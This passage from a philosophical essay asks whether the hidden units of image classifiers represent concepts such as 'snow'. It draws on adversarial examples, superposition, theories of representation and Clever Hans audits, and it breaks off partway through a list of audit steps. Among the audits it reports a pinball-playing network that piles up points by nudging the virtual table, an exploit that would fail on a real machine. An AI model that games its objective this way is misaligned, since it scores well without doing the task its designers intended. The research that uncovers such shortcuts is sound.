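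Boge relies mainly on two later findings, in which the attacker needs less knowledge or the defender has had a chance to prepare. One concerns "unforeseen attacks". Goodfellow and colleagues found that training a network that read handwritten digits on adversarial examples reduced its error rate on their own attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. But a network trained to resist one kind of attack is likely to fail against another, such as artificial snow or fog. Boge stresses that heavier snow wasn't generally more likely to cause a mistake, even though it hid more of the object, so what makes a picture hard for the network is different from what makes it hard for us.

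The other finding is about "blind spots", which are pictures that a network labels correctly although they are unlike its training pictures, as measured by the distance between their activations in a hidden layer. Slightly shifting and rescaling the pixel values of such a picture makes it easy to attack, and training on adversarial examples doesn't help. Boge has this finding in mind when he compares the network to Alex and the ellipse. Because the network's success on these unusual pictures is fragile, it is weaker evidence that the network has grasped something general.

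### Can people see what the network sees?

If the pictures that fool networks looked like nothing to people, that would suggest that networks and people recognise things in very different ways. To test whether they do look like nothing, Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people pictures that had fooled a network and asked them to guess what the network had called each one.

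In the first of eight experiments, 200 people saw 48 abstract patterns that a network had labelled as familiar things, such as a bagel or a pinwheel. For each pattern, they chose between the network's label and the label of another pattern picked at random. They chose the network's label 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

This might show only that people noticed simple similarities, such as that bagels are roughly the same colour as an orange-yellow blob. So in another experiment, people had to choose between the network's first and second choices, such as "bagel" and "pretzel". They tended to prefer the first choice for 71% of the patterns. When they could choose from all 48 labels, the network's label was among their five most popular answers for 63% of the patterns, compared with about 10% by chance. The results were much the same when the researchers asked "What is this?"

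Later experiments used altered pictures of real things. In some photographs, the alteration covered only about 2% of the pixels, near the border. People were again better than chance at guessing the network's label, perhaps because the altered patch sometimes looked like a small version of the object the label named.

Zhou and Firestone conclude that people and networks respond to some of the same visual features. They also suggest that the mistakes look so strange because a classifier has to choose one of its labels for every picture. People distinguish between looking *like* something and looking to *be* that thing, as when a cloud looks like a dog, but a classifier has no way to express this difference. When it calls a golden blob a bagel, it may be choosing the label that fits best.

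Boge replies that these pictures are a selected subset and don't represent all the ways of fooling a network. This is fair, and Zhou and Firestone themselves doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda. Choosing the better of two labels is also much easier than recognising an object.

But they give a reason why the panda may be a poor test of concepts. The alteration is so slight that people may miss it simply because their eyes can't pick it up, and in many such pictures it is too small to change what a monitor displays. If you can't detect a change, your not being fooled by it is no evidence about your concept of a panda. The glasses and the artificial snow are better evidence for Boge, because people see them and still recognise what is in the picture.

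### Artefacts of the instrument

Buckner questions another assumption of the argument from adversarial examples, that a pattern people can't see is a mere pixel pattern and so not something a concept could be about. Ilyas and colleagues had shown in an experiment that some invisible patterns help to predict the labels of ordinary photographs. Buckner thinks some of these patterns may be real properties of things that only a machine can detect, while others may be artefacts of the way the network processes its data.

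Photographs often contain artefacts of this sort, such as lens flares, which are streaks or spots of light caused by reflections inside the camera. Buckner's other example is the Gibbs phenomenon, in which ripples appear next to a sharp edge when we build the edge from a limited number of smooth waves. Both can be useful for prediction. A flare is a good sign that there was a bright light nearby, although the scene itself contained no streak. Scientists who want to understand the scene still treat flares as a nuisance. Buckner argues that we need a theory of such artefacts for neural networks before we can decide what their invisible patterns are.

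Boge thinks it "quite a stretch" to say that fooled networks have alien concepts. But if a pattern belongs to Buckner's first kind, the network is responding to something real for which we have no word. Boge accepts that this can happen, but he would call whatever responds to such a property a functional concept proxy. We can't tell from the adversarial example alone whether that name is right, because the network may still grasp the property even though it isn't the one we had in mind.

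The smudges could also be of Buckner's second kind, artefacts of how generators build pictures. If so, they have no bearing on what the rest of the picture or the units behind it represent, just as a lens flare doesn't stop a photograph from being of a bedroom.

### Seeing a bed that isn't there

An attack changes a network's hidden activations as well as its final label. In a 2020 study, Bau and colleagues altered a photograph of a ski resort until VGG-16 classified it as a bedroom. The units for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, while those for beds, people's heads and sofas became more active in places where the photograph showed none of these things. Across 1,000 attacked pictures, the units that changed most were those that mattered most to the original label and to the wrong one.

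This is not very surprising, because the researchers counted a unit as important if the label depended on it, so we would expect an attack that changes the label to change those units. But the result does show that the mistake happened before the later layers, when a ski slope activated the bed unit. The later layers then received strong signals from the bed and sofa units and produced the label "bedroom", just as they do for a real bedroom.

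Someone who believes that units have meanings can describe this as misrepresentation. The unit is wrong because it means "bed" and there is no bed. Similarly, a person who hallucinates a bed might sensibly conclude that she is in a bedroom. On this description, the attack is no evidence that the network lacks the connection between beds and bedrooms.

Boge can instead say that the bed unit responds to a pixel pattern that usually comes with beds. On this description, the attack added that pattern to the ski slope, and the unit responded as it always does, without misrepresenting anything. Both descriptions fit the activations, but the attack makes Boge's more attractive than it was before. If an invisible change can activate the bed unit on a ski slope, the unit is less closely linked to beds than the dissection scores for ordinary photographs suggest.

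### Too many features for too few units

A proposal that two teams developed in 2025 would explain how a unit or direction could have a fairly definite meaning and still be easy to fool. It starts from *superposition*, which happens when a layer represents more features than it has units. It can do this by giving each feature a direction, but the directions can't all be at right angles, so they interfere with one another. If a<sub>i</sub> is how strongly feature i is present and v<sub>i</sub> is its direction (with length 1), then the signal for feature j is

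a<sub>j</sub> + Σ a<sub>i</sub> (v<sub>j</sub> · v<sub>i</sub>),

where the sum covers all the other features. In ordinary pictures most features are absent, so the sum is small. An attacker can make it large by adding a little of many features at once. Suppose "bed" has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 50 other features. Raising all of them by 0.2 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1 to the signal for "bed", which may be as much as a real bed would add. The picture would contain no bed, and no pattern that usually goes with beds either.

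Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to fool, and training them to resist attacks reduced their superposition. They could not control superposition in a real image network, but they found that sparse autoencoders reconstructed a ResNet-18's activations better if it had been trained to resist attacks, as one would expect if it had less superposition. They think superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples.

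Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, make the more modest claim that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but isn't the only cause. They used an artificial task in which they could calculate the right answer for any input, so they knew that an attack had fooled the network without changing the right answer. They predicted the best attack from the directions the network had learned. Attacks found by a standard method closely matched the prediction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random changes scored about 0. Attacks on image classifiers with an artificially narrow layer also had the predicted structure.

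If this is right, the fact that a tiny change fools the network doesn't by itself show that the network had learned only a loose correlation. The directions could track the right things in ordinary pictures and fail only because they are crowded together. Gorton and Lewis suggest that this could explain the result of Ilyas and colleagues, since an attack would activate odd combinations of parts that the network uses.

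However, the proposal doesn't show that the directions have meanings, because the features in the small networks are just numbers that the researchers chose. Boge could also say that if a mixture of 50 irrelevant things can produce the signal for "bed", then "bed" is at best a rough description of what the signal stands for.

### Which errors count?

People who have concepts also make systematic mistakes. Zhou and Firestone mention an experiment in which researchers altered pictures of animals, taking account of how the human eye works, so that people who saw them for 63 milliseconds confused dogs with cats. In a familiar illusion, two equal lines look unequal to nearly everyone because the arrowheads on their ends point in different directions, yet nobody concludes that people lack the concept of length. So the mistakes Boge cites, the smudges and the adversarial examples, don't by themselves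 show that a network lacks concepts, even when every network of a certain kind makes them.

A mistake that looks bizarre to us is not good evidence that a network lacks concepts. If we treated only humanlike mistakes as signs of a concept, we would be testing whether networks see as we do, not whether they have concepts. A creature with much sharper eyes than ours might be fooled by things we can't see and still have concepts.

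What happens after the mistake seems more relevant. Someone who sees the two lines can measure them and decide that they are equal, even though they still look unequal. The officer, once he hears about the make-up, can look at the man's ears next time. In both cases, the person can discover the error because the concept is connected to other concepts. Other people also help us discover errors. Freiesleben and König point out that people have shared concepts partly because they need to communicate, and that this need plays no part in how networks are trained.

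An ordinary classifier does badly by this standard. It can learn from its mistakes if engineers train it further, but the training may not protect it from a slightly different attack. This is better evidence for Boge than the panda example alone, because he requires concepts to be revisable. But the classifier passes each image through its layers once and outputs a label without checking it, so it is rather like the people who saw each picture for only 63 milliseconds.

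A model that can answer questions about pictures allows a fairer test. Suppose an attack makes it call a panda a gibbon, and we then ask what colour the animal is, how long its arms are and what it is eating. If it describes a brown animal with long arms, its answers are wrong but consistent with one another, as they would be if it had the concept "gibbon" and had been misled about what the picture showed. If it describes a black and white animal eating bamboo and still calls it a gibbon, even after we point out the conflict, then the word "gibbon" isn't connected to the rest of what it can report, which would support Boge.

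## What a meaning adds to an explanation

Boge claims that pixel correlations explain a network's behaviour as well as meanings do, and we can't tell from the network's mistakes whether he is right. To compare the two explanations directly, we need to know what can make one true explanation better than another.

### The pigeon that pecked at red

In 1992 the philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon, Sophie, who has learned to peck at red targets and nothing else. She is shown a scarlet target and pecks. Yablo held that the target's being red caused the peck and its being scarlet did not. Woodward's *Proportionality* (2021) explains that "scarlet" is too specific, because it leaves out that Sophie would have pecked at other shades of red. "Coloured" is too broad, because she wouldn't peck at a blue target.

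Yablo makes this more exact in *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*. One possible cause *screens off* another if the effect would still have happened with the first and without the second. Red screens off scarlet, since Sophie would have pecked at a crimson target. Yablo treats redness as a part of scarletness, because a scarlet thing is red and something more. A cause is *proportional* to its effect if none of its parts screens it off and it screens off everything it is part of. Scarlet is not proportional to Sophie's pecking, because red, one of its parts, screens it off.

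This condition is too strict to apply to every true causal claim. Woodward discusses a counterexample from Shapiro and Sober, in which a quantity Y equals 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22. If X is 3 today, that value surely caused Y to be 6, even though 22 would have had the same effect. Woodward therefore makes proportionality a matter of degree. A causal claim is false if it implies a dependence that doesn't exist, and it is worse the more of the actual dependence it leaves out.

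Suppose a hidden unit is active for leafy oaks, snowy pines, bare birches and heads of broccoli, but not for lawns or telegraph poles. We could give several descriptions of what activates it.

| Description of the cause | Wrongly includes | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| These exact pixel values | Nothing | Every other picture that activates the unit |
| "Green" | Lawns | Snowy pines, bare birches |
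| "Tree" | Nothing | Broccoli |
| "Branching top on a stem" | Nothing | Nothing |

"Tree" explains an activation much better than the exact pixel values do, for the same reason that "red" is better than "scarlet". A list of 150,528 numbers leaves out what the photograph has in common with all the others that would have had the same effect. But Boge can instead describe a visual pattern, as in the last row, and this explains the activation better than "tree" does. Proportionality favours general descriptions, and a description of a pattern can be general too.

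Even if the unit didn't respond to broccoli, so that "tree" were the best explanation of its response, it wouldn't follow that the unit represents trees. Litmus paper turns red in vinegar, lemon juice and battery acid. "Acid" explains the change better than "vinegar", but we don't need to suppose that the paper's colour represents acid to the paper. Similarly, red is the best explanation of Sophie's peck, but nobody thinks the peck means "red".

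### A job for a representation

*Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) compares a thermometer with a rock. Both carry information, but the thermometer, unlike an ordinary rock, seems to have the function of representing the temperature. In this usage, a representation can be false, whereas information is always true. Boge also expects content to be something that can be false, and cites Hutto and Myin, for whom a mental representation presents the world as being a certain way when it might not be.

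The philosopher William Ramsey demands that a representation do a job *as* a representation, so that knowing what it stands for helps us understand the system better. Many parts of a machine don't meet this demand. When a pianist presses a key, a series of levers throws a hammer at a string. The levers reliably respond to the key and cause the note, but we would learn nothing about pianos from being told that a lever stands for the key.

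The snow unit looks like one of these levers. Photographs of snow raise its activation, which raises the score for "ski resort", and we can follow the whole process without asking what the activation stands for.

A group of units might do better than a single unit. Williams and colleagues mention theories that base content on a structural correspondence between internal activity and something outside, as when a map's layout matches a town's. A single activation can only be higher or lower, so it has little structure to match. But suppose a layer's activations for snow, slush and water lay in that order along some direction, and later layers used the order to deal with half-melted snow. The correspondence would then help explain why the network succeeded, which is the sort of explanatory role Ramsey has in mind.

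### Is "snow" only a gloss?

Frances Egan argues that content plays no part in the explanations of cognitive neuroscience. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, sets out her argument and tries to answer it. Suppose researchers report that some brain cells represent faces. The cells' activity also goes with two dots above a curved line, so the researchers could have chosen that description. Egan thinks they choose "face" because it helps readers see why the research matters. She calls it a *gloss* on the theory proper, which has three parts:

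- the mathematical function that the cells compute;
- the structures and processes that compute it;
- facts about what the cells' activity goes with in normal surroundings.

For the snow unit, the function is a weighted sum with negative results replaced by zero, and the processes are those of the network's layers. One of the facts about surroundings is that high activations usually go with snow. Egan's theory can therefore use the word "snow" to explain why the classifier does well on ski resorts. It leaves out only the claim that the unit *means* snow. This would be a good position for Boge, since he would no longer have to explain everything in terms of pixels.

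Egan would admit content into the theory on two conditions. First, researchers must distinguish internal states partly by their content, so that a change in content would be a change in the system itself. Second, a natural relation must determine the content, regardless of what researchers find convenient.

Heemskerk argues that a study of macaques by Chang and Tsao (2017) meets both conditions. They described each face with 50 numbers, 25 for its shape and 25 for its appearance, such as the texture and hue of the skin. A face cell multiplies each number by a weight of its own and adds up the results. Some cells respond mainly to shape and others mainly to appearance. Since both kinds compute the same function, Heemskerk concludes that Chang and Tsao distinguish them by content. According to Heemskerk, the brain's limits determine this content, because a cell can represent only what earlier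 stages can detect and later stages can decode.

The units of an image network also compute weighted sums, so the argument seems to apply to them. One could object that different weights make different functions. Heemskerk replies that no mathematical principle determines a cell's weights, and that we know them only from how the cell responds to faces. This reply is weaker for a network, because its weights are stored in a file. An engineer can distinguish the snow unit from the tree unit without knowing what either responds to. She would still need to know what they respond to in order to explain why they help with ski resorts, but Egan's third kind of fact already covers that.

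Heemskerk's defence also gives only limited support to the view that units mean "snow". Chang and Tsao defined "shape" technically, using landmarks that people had marked on 200 faces. They didn't define "face" in this way, so Heemskerk accepts that "face" is only a gloss. By the same standard, a snow unit's content would be some measurable visual property that the later layers use, and "snow" would be our gloss on it. Such a property is very close to one of Boge's pixel patterns.

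### Information, use and error

Harding's conditions are easier to test than Ramsey's or Egan's, because they require only that a unit carries information, that the network uses this information, and that the unit can misrepresent. The snow unit seems to meet all three. Its activation helps predict snow, removing the unit harms the network's recognition of ski resorts, and a white sand dune could activate it by mistake.

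But the unit also meets these conditions for "white textured area". Its activation helps to predict such areas, the same ablation shows that the network uses it, and an attacker could activate it where there is no such area. Williams and colleagues report Harding's argument that one method, iterative null space projection, has this problem because it fails to distinguish the content researchers have in mind from content that accompanies it. The method finds a direction that a linear classifier can use to detect a property, removes that direction, and repeats the process until the classifier fails. If snow was white in all the pictures, removing "snow" will also remove much of "white".

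*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding makes representation relative to a task, which makes it less useful for explaining what a system does in general. This is fair, and the objection also applies to functional concept proxies, which Boge defines relative to tasks too. The paper also rejects the condition about misrepresentation, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves. But without that condition, it's hard to say how a proxy that means snow differs from one that only correlates with it.

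Baker and colleagues derive the possibility of error either from an assumed task or from the format that later stages can use. The two-pixel task, where the label is 1 if the pixels differ, shows how the format matters. The pixels contain all the information about the label, but a later stage that can only compare a weighted sum with a threshold will get at most three of the four pictures right. If we count only the information this stage can use, the fourth picture is misrepresented. The idea suits image networks, whose units start from weighted sums. But it doesn't help us choose between "snow" and "white textured area", because the later stage could be wrong about either.

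### The frog and the fly

Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) uses representation to explain why a system succeeds and misrepresentation to explain why it fails. It belongs to the tradition of *teleosemantics*, which bases content on function. According to the 2026 conference paper *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, in the standard version an internal state represents whatever it has the function of carrying information about. The state gets this function from its history, through natural selection or a process such as learning from feedback.

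For example, activity in the brains of ancestral frogs may have helped them survive by carrying information about flies. The same activity in frogs today would then represent flies. But the ancestral frogs snapped at small dark moving things, most of which were flies, so their history also fits the meaning "small dark moving thing". A frog that snaps at a pellet today has made a mistake if the activity means "fly", but not if it means "small dark moving thing".

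One way to decide is to ask what benefited the frogs. Only flies fed them, so the snapping survived because it caught flies. Another is to ask what the animal can detect. Heemskerk, drawing on Karen Neander, points out that flies may make a toad more likely to feed even if the toad can decode only little black dots. On Heemskerk's view, such limits on decoding restrict what a representation can mean.

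For the classifier, snow corresponds to the fly and white textured areas to the dots. Shea's approach seems to favour "snow", because white areas are a useful sign of a ski resort only if they are usually snow. But training differs from evolution. A pellet doesn't feed a frog, even if it looks like a fly. A white area in a photograph labelled "ski resort", however, lowers the classifier's loss by the same amount whether it is snow, foam or white paint, because the loss depends only on the pixels and the label. Training therefore rewarded the response to the pattern itself, and snow is relevant because it explains why the pattern and the label occurred together. This makes "white textured area" a better candidate for the unit's content than "small dark moving thing" is for the frog's.

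Boge goes further and says that if the patterns a network learns have any conditions of satisfaction, these are "exhausted" by the training algorithm's stopping near a minimum of the loss. That can't be quite right as an account of error. The loss is an average over many photographs, and training can reach a minimum even if the snow unit is active for one particular dune. So we can't tell from the minimum whether the unit's activation for that dune was a mistake.

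### Training history or present use?

Philosophers also disagree about whether to look to a network's history to find out what it represents. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, another 2026 paper, applies the historical approach to language models and concludes that their activations at first represent statistics about what occurs together in text, and that further training redirects them towards the beliefs people express in texts and annotations. If image classifiers are similar, their units represent statistics about pixels, or perhaps what annotators call a ski resort, but not snow on a mountain. The paper adds that a system may not need to represent the world to be competent at tasks about the world, at least where the competence is understanding. This fits Boge's view that networks succeed without content.

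*Doing without etiological functions* argues that AI systems are artifacts, so their functions come from what people design, deploy or use them to do. A part has a function if it contributes to that purpose, even if nobody knows about the part. For example, Roman concrete lasts in seawater because minerals in it form plates that resist cracks. The Romans didn't know about the plates, but the minerals still had the function of forming them because this served the builders' purpose. Similarly, a hidden unit could have the function of carrying information about snow. If it failed to do so, it would malfunction and misrepresent. The paper's main reason for preferring this account is that researchers usually look inside a model to explain how it performs the tasks people use it for now.

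This gives us a clear standard of error, but it lets content change too easily. Suppose a rescue service uses the classifier to find roads covered in snow, while a printing company uses an exact copy to find pale areas that need little ink. The same unit would mean "snow" for the rescue service and "pale area" for the printers. This fails Egan's condition that a change in content must be a change in the system itself. Boge could also say, as he did of a regression with a term for socio-economic status, that the meaning is there because we put it there.

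### Statistics without meanings

If neither history nor use gives the unit the meaning "snow", we may want an explanation that doesn't need meanings but is still more general than a list of pixels. Räz (2022), in *Understanding Deep Learning with Statistical Relevance*, bases one on the philosopher Wesley Salmon's model, in which we explain something by sorting cases according to whatever makes a difference to its probability.

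Suppose that 200 of 1,000 photographs are of ski resorts. We first sort all 1,000 by whether they contain a large white area, then sort those that do by whether a dark jagged edge lies above that area.

| Group | Photographs | Ski resorts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No large white area | 750 | 20 | 2.7% |
| Large white area | 250 | 180 | 72% |
| – with a jagged edge | 200 | 170 | 85% |
| – without a jagged edge | 50 | 10 | 20% |

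The white area is statistically relevant because it changes the probability. The edge is also relevant, so the group of 250 was not *homogeneous*. If nothing else changes the probability among the 200 photographs with an edge, that group is homogeneous and we can stop dividing it.

Räz proves that sorting cases into homogeneous groups is equivalent to finding a *minimal sufficient statistic*. A summary T(x) of a photograph x is sufficient for the label y if

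P(y | x) = P(y | T(x)),

so that knowing all the pixels would tell us no more about the label than the summary does. It is minimal if it makes no unnecessary distinctions. Räz connects this with neural networks through the Information Bottleneck method, which looks for a summary that keeps what is informative about the label and discards as much of the rest as possible.

This further weakens the argument from the pigeon, because a minimal summary ignores every difference that doesn't affect the label, just as "red" ignores the difference between scarlet and crimson. A statistical explanation can therefore be as general as we like without mentioning meanings.

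However, the groups depend on the collection of photographs. If we added 300 photographs of salt flats below dark mountains, the homogeneous group of 200 would become a mixed group of 500, only 34% of it ski resorts, and we would have to find a new way to divide it. We can't tell from the original sorting which photographs of snow and salt the network would confuse. The sorting also explains why certain photographs tend to have certain labels, but not how the network computes those labels.

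### Duede on parts and wholes

In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) argues that the evidence doesn't justify treating a network's units, layers or weights as representing individual aspects of the world. Duede accepts that the network as a whole represents something, since its inputs and outputs correspond to things we can identify. But Duede thinks networks are highly idealised, in a similar way to a lattice gas automaton, which simulates a flowing liquid using points on a grid and discrete time steps. The automaton can reproduce the large-scale flow, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the liquid contains a grid. In an ordinary regression, by contrast, nearly every variable corresponds to something in the world.

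Duede gives the example of a network that predicts formation enthalpy, a property of materials. Its makers reported that the first layer grouped chemical elements much as the periodic table does, and that later layers represented interactions between elements. They took this as a sign that the network had learned essential knowledge of chemistry. Duede replies that they had assumed what they needed to show. Each layer transforms the numbers from the previous one, but that is no reason to think it combines simple concepts into more complex ones.

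Duede also argues that a unit's contribution is too accidental to be a meaning. Adding one training example, changing the learning rate or training again can alter the contribution of every unit. We therefore shouldn't expect the same unit to track snow in two networks, but it may still have a meaning in each. English speakers say "snow" and Germans say "Schnee" by historical accident, yet both words have a meaning.

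Duede also considers the idea that every unit helps represent everything, so only the whole network could represent anything. That doesn't fit the scene classifier very well, since removing just 20 units nearly destroyed its ability to recognise ski resorts. Duede relies less on experiments of this kind than on general considerations and heat maps, which mark the parts of a picture that affect the label. Freiesleben takes a middle position, that networks may learn human concepts but don't represent them in individual units.

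Duede only partly supports Boge's position. Duede asks whether scientists can read a network, part by part, as a detailed model of the world. He thinks that networks obviously have representations in the sense common in neuroscience, where a representation is a mechanism that affects behaviour or helps to achieve a goal. Boge would call many of these functional concept proxies. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) suggests that a network could become a scientific representation if its makers built theoretical constraints into the architecture. Researchers would then have a reason to interpret its parts before they saw what activated them, though the reason would come from the makers' theory.

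### Does a proxy explain more than a correlation?

Boge rejects meanings because correlations explain networks equally well, but he also says that functional concept proxies are the major reason for the networks' success. By the same reasoning, he should reject proxies too, unless they explain something that correlations don't.

Meanings explain more than pixel correlations do. Suppose that a network both labels dogs and locates them. If we know only that some pixel patterns correlate with the label and some with the location, we can't predict how the failure of one ability would affect the other. If a single proxy is responsible for both, switching it off should damage both, and mostly for the same photographs, much as Alzheimer's patients fail on the same items in different tasks.

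Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the term *redescription fallacy* for the argument that because a language model is trained to predict words, predicting words is all it does. This confuses what shaped the system with a complete description of what it does. "The classifier just learned correlations between pixels and labels" would be the same mistake if offered as the whole explanation. Boge avoids the mistake by positing a proxy, because he is then making a claim about what is inside the network and what it causes.

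On the fairest reading of "Functional Concept Proxies", a proxy is a part of the network that tracks a pixel pattern and affects what the network does. The paper should then compare meanings with proxies, and not only with correlations. A proxy for "snow" explains the network's success in a given set of tasks, but we can't infer from it which new tasks the network could manage. If that part of the network meant "snow", we would expect it to help wherever knowing about snow is useful.

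### Where the two explanations differ

The descriptions "snow" and "white textured area" lead to different predictions about pictures and tasks missing from the training data. To test these predictions, researchers would have to state both descriptions before looking at the results. Otherwise they could always find some function of the pixels that fits, or excuse any failure of "snow" as a misrepresentation.

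| Test | Prediction from "snow" | Prediction from "white textured area" |
|---|---|---|
| Show blue-grey snow at dusk | The unit is active | The unit is inactive |
| Show a salt flat from far away, then close up | The unit may be active at first, but not close up | The unit is active both times |
| Force the unit on in a picture of a green meadow | Scores rise for glaciers and igloos | Scores also rise for white beaches |
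| Use white snow to train a new output for "below freezing" | The output also works for snow at dusk | The output fails at dusk |

A unit that means "snow" can still respond to a salt flat by mistake, so one such activation proves little. But if the unit tracks snow, it should make fewer mistakes when the evidence is clearer. If it still responds when individual salt crystals fill the picture, it probably tracks something other than snow.

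The meadow test shows how the later layers use the unit's activation. Ablation on ski resorts alone can't distinguish the snow reading from the whiteness reading, so the test uses labels for which snow and whiteness have different implications.

The new output for "below freezing" tests whether the unit helps with a task it was not trained on. Engineers should train only the new output, because changing the existing layers might let the network learn a second pattern. They should then switch off the snow unit. If the output still works, the unit is not responsible for its success.

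Researchers already run similar tests on language models. Millière and Buckner report that models trained only on sentences in which the subject stands next to the verb can still make the two agree when many words separate them. In another study, erasing information about singular and plural from a model's activations made it worse at this kind of task. For images, researchers could train a network without any photographs of snow at dusk, test whether it recognises snow in such photographs, and then switch off the unit that seems responsible. Klotz and colleagues' edited photographs of birds come closest to this, but the dusk test would also separate the property from its usual appearance.

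If the unit passed every test in the table, Boge could answer that it responds to a longer list of patterns than we had thought, including blue-grey ones. Yablo's example of a cat that jumps onto a roof because it wants to get there shows what is wrong with extending the list indefinitely. Many different brain states could amount to that desire, and Yablo, following Quine, doubts that any manageable description of the cat's anatomy would cover them all. Their relation to the roof, which is outside the cat, unites them. Snow would unite the patterns in the same way if white, grey and pink snow and drawings of snow all activated the unit, and we could extend the list correctly only by asking what else snow looks like.

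That would give "snow" a role in the explanation that no pixel pattern could fill. Egan could still say that the unit's activation correlates with snow without meaning "snow". To answer her, we would need evidence that the network treats a mismatch between the activation and the scene as an error, for instance by lowering the unit's activation when other parts of the picture show that the white ground is salt. A network that passes each picture through its layers once could do this only if its earlier layers had already combined the evidence. A network that can process the picture again could first activate the unit and then correct it, and researchers could observe the correction.

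## Consequences for interpreting and checking networks

If the label "snow" names a proxy, it is reliable only for the kinds of picture and task on which someone has tested the unit. Suppose a road authority wants to use the scene classifier's snow unit to find snow-covered roads in traffic-camera pictures. The evidence for the label comes from photographs of scenes such as ski resorts, and none of it covers slush under orange street lamps. The authority should mark the snow in several hundred of its own pictures, including some of wet and salted roads. It can then use half of them to choose a threshold for the unit and the other half to count the unit's mistakes.

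Someone who believes the unit means "snow" has more reason to expect it to pass, but should run the same test, just as an engineer would check a thermometer before using it in a furnace.

A search that finds nothing needs the same care. An auditor who finds no "ruler" unit in a skin-cancer classifier may have used too few pictures with rulers, or the information may be spread over many units. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) recommends treating concept-based explanations as claims to audit, because they can depend on which example pictures, dataset and layer researchers choose.

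### Clever Hans

Clever Hans was a horse who seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with his hoof, until closer analysis showed that he was watching for subtle cues from his trainer. Researchers use his name for systems that succeed by relying on shortcuts.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, looked for such systems with a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the output f(x) for one picture and works backwards, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed into it, according to how much they contributed. Every pixel p ends up with a score R<sub>p</sub>, and the scores add up to the output:

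Σ R<sub>p</sub> = f(x).

The scores form a heatmap of the picture. The calculation passes through all the hidden units but doesn't require knowing what any of them responds to.

The researchers compared a deep network with an older kind of image classifier that recognised horses about as well. The deep network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. When they removed the tag, the evidence for "horse" became much weaker. When they pasted it onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's output changed from "car" to "horse".

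The deep network had also learned a shortcut for recognising aeroplanes, using plain blue borders as a sign of one. It accepts only square pictures, so a program fills in the borders of the others, and for aeroplanes the filling was mostly plain blue. People who looked through the heatmaps missed this shortcut, and it was discovered only when a program sorted the heatmaps into groups.

A third system played a video game of pinball better than people do. Its heatmaps showed that it ignored the flippers and attended to a few high-scoring switches. The researchers watched the games and saw that this was because the network scored indefinitely by nudging the virtual table to roll the ball back and forth over a switch, a tactic that would soon have ended the game on a real pinball machine.

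Boge describes this network as having an erroneous proxy for pinball, as if pinball were mostly a "nudging game". That goes beyond the evidence, because the heatmaps show which parts of the screen mattered, not whether anything inside the network played the role of a concept of pinball. We can also predict that the strategy would fail on a real machine without assuming the network has such a proxy.

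Researchers didn't need to name a unit to find any of these faults. When the heatmaps weren't enough, they needed more evidence about inputs and behaviour, such as the edited photograph of the Ferrari or a recording of the game.

### Text on an X-ray

Similar faults occur in systems that learn without category labels. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) found them in every anomaly detection model it studied. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues extended the search to general-purpose networks whose activations other people reuse for their own tasks. A fault in such a network can affect every system built on it. The study was later published as a journal article, *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025).

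One of these networks was PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on medical images and their captions. The researchers used its activations to build a classifier for COVID-19 in chest X-rays, which reached a balanced accuracy of 88.6%. The X-rays without COVID-19 came from two collections. The classifier was right about all 45 of these test images from one collection, but raised false alarms for 10 of the 25 (40%) from the other, which was more varied and also supplied all the COVID-19 cases. The false alarm rate across both collections was only 14%.

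To find out why, Kauffmann and colleagues examined what made PubMedCLIP represent two X-rays as similar. They measured the similarity of two pictures by multiplying their activations unit by unit and adding up the results. They then traced this total back to pairs of places, one in each picture. In the examples they show, two COVID-19 X-rays counted as similar because both had writing on them.

The original CLIP had the same weakness, relying on a logo in the corner to match pictures of garbage trucks. Putting the logo on every picture reduced the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP from 85.0% to 80.5%.

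To repair CLIP, the researchers removed the channels in an early layer that responded most to text, and accuracy on the pictures with logos rose to 85.0%. As with the snow unit, the effect is the same whether the channels mean "text" or only respond to rows of small, sharp strokes.

Another of their examples involved no nameable concept. A simple program for finding manufacturing defects compared each new picture with pictures of good items, pixel by pixel. Heatmaps showed that it relied mainly on the defect itself, but also on the background. The researchers separated fine detail from broad areas and traced the background's contribution to the finest detail. They then shrank the pictures with a better method that smooths this detail away. Although this improved the pictures, the share of defects that the program missed rose from 4% to 26%. This explanation in terms of pixel patterns is complete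 and useful, as Boge would expect.

### An audit of a skin-cancer classifier

Heatmaps work best when a shortcut is in a specific part of the image. A person's sex may affect a brain scan in many places at once, and an auditor could not tell from a heatmap with many bright spots that the spots were related to sex. To check for this kind of shortcut, the auditor has to start from a list of concepts.

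Training a probe for each concept, the obvious method, can give misleading results when concepts are correlated in the auditor's own photographs. Suppose nearly all the melanomas in those photographs have a ruler beside them. A probe can then predict the ruler from the activations of a network that recognises melanoma, even if the network ignores rulers.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, propose a method that makes the concepts compete. They tested it on versions of VGG-16 that classified skin conditions. In the training photographs for some of these, they had added the outline of a microscope lens to a share of the melanomas, so they knew which networks had a shortcut to learn. Their audit went like this:

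1. Take 2,459 photographs that the network has not seen, with notes on which of nine artifacts each one contains (such as rulers, sticking plasters and the lens) and which of nine diagnoses is correct.
2. Record the network's activations in several layers.
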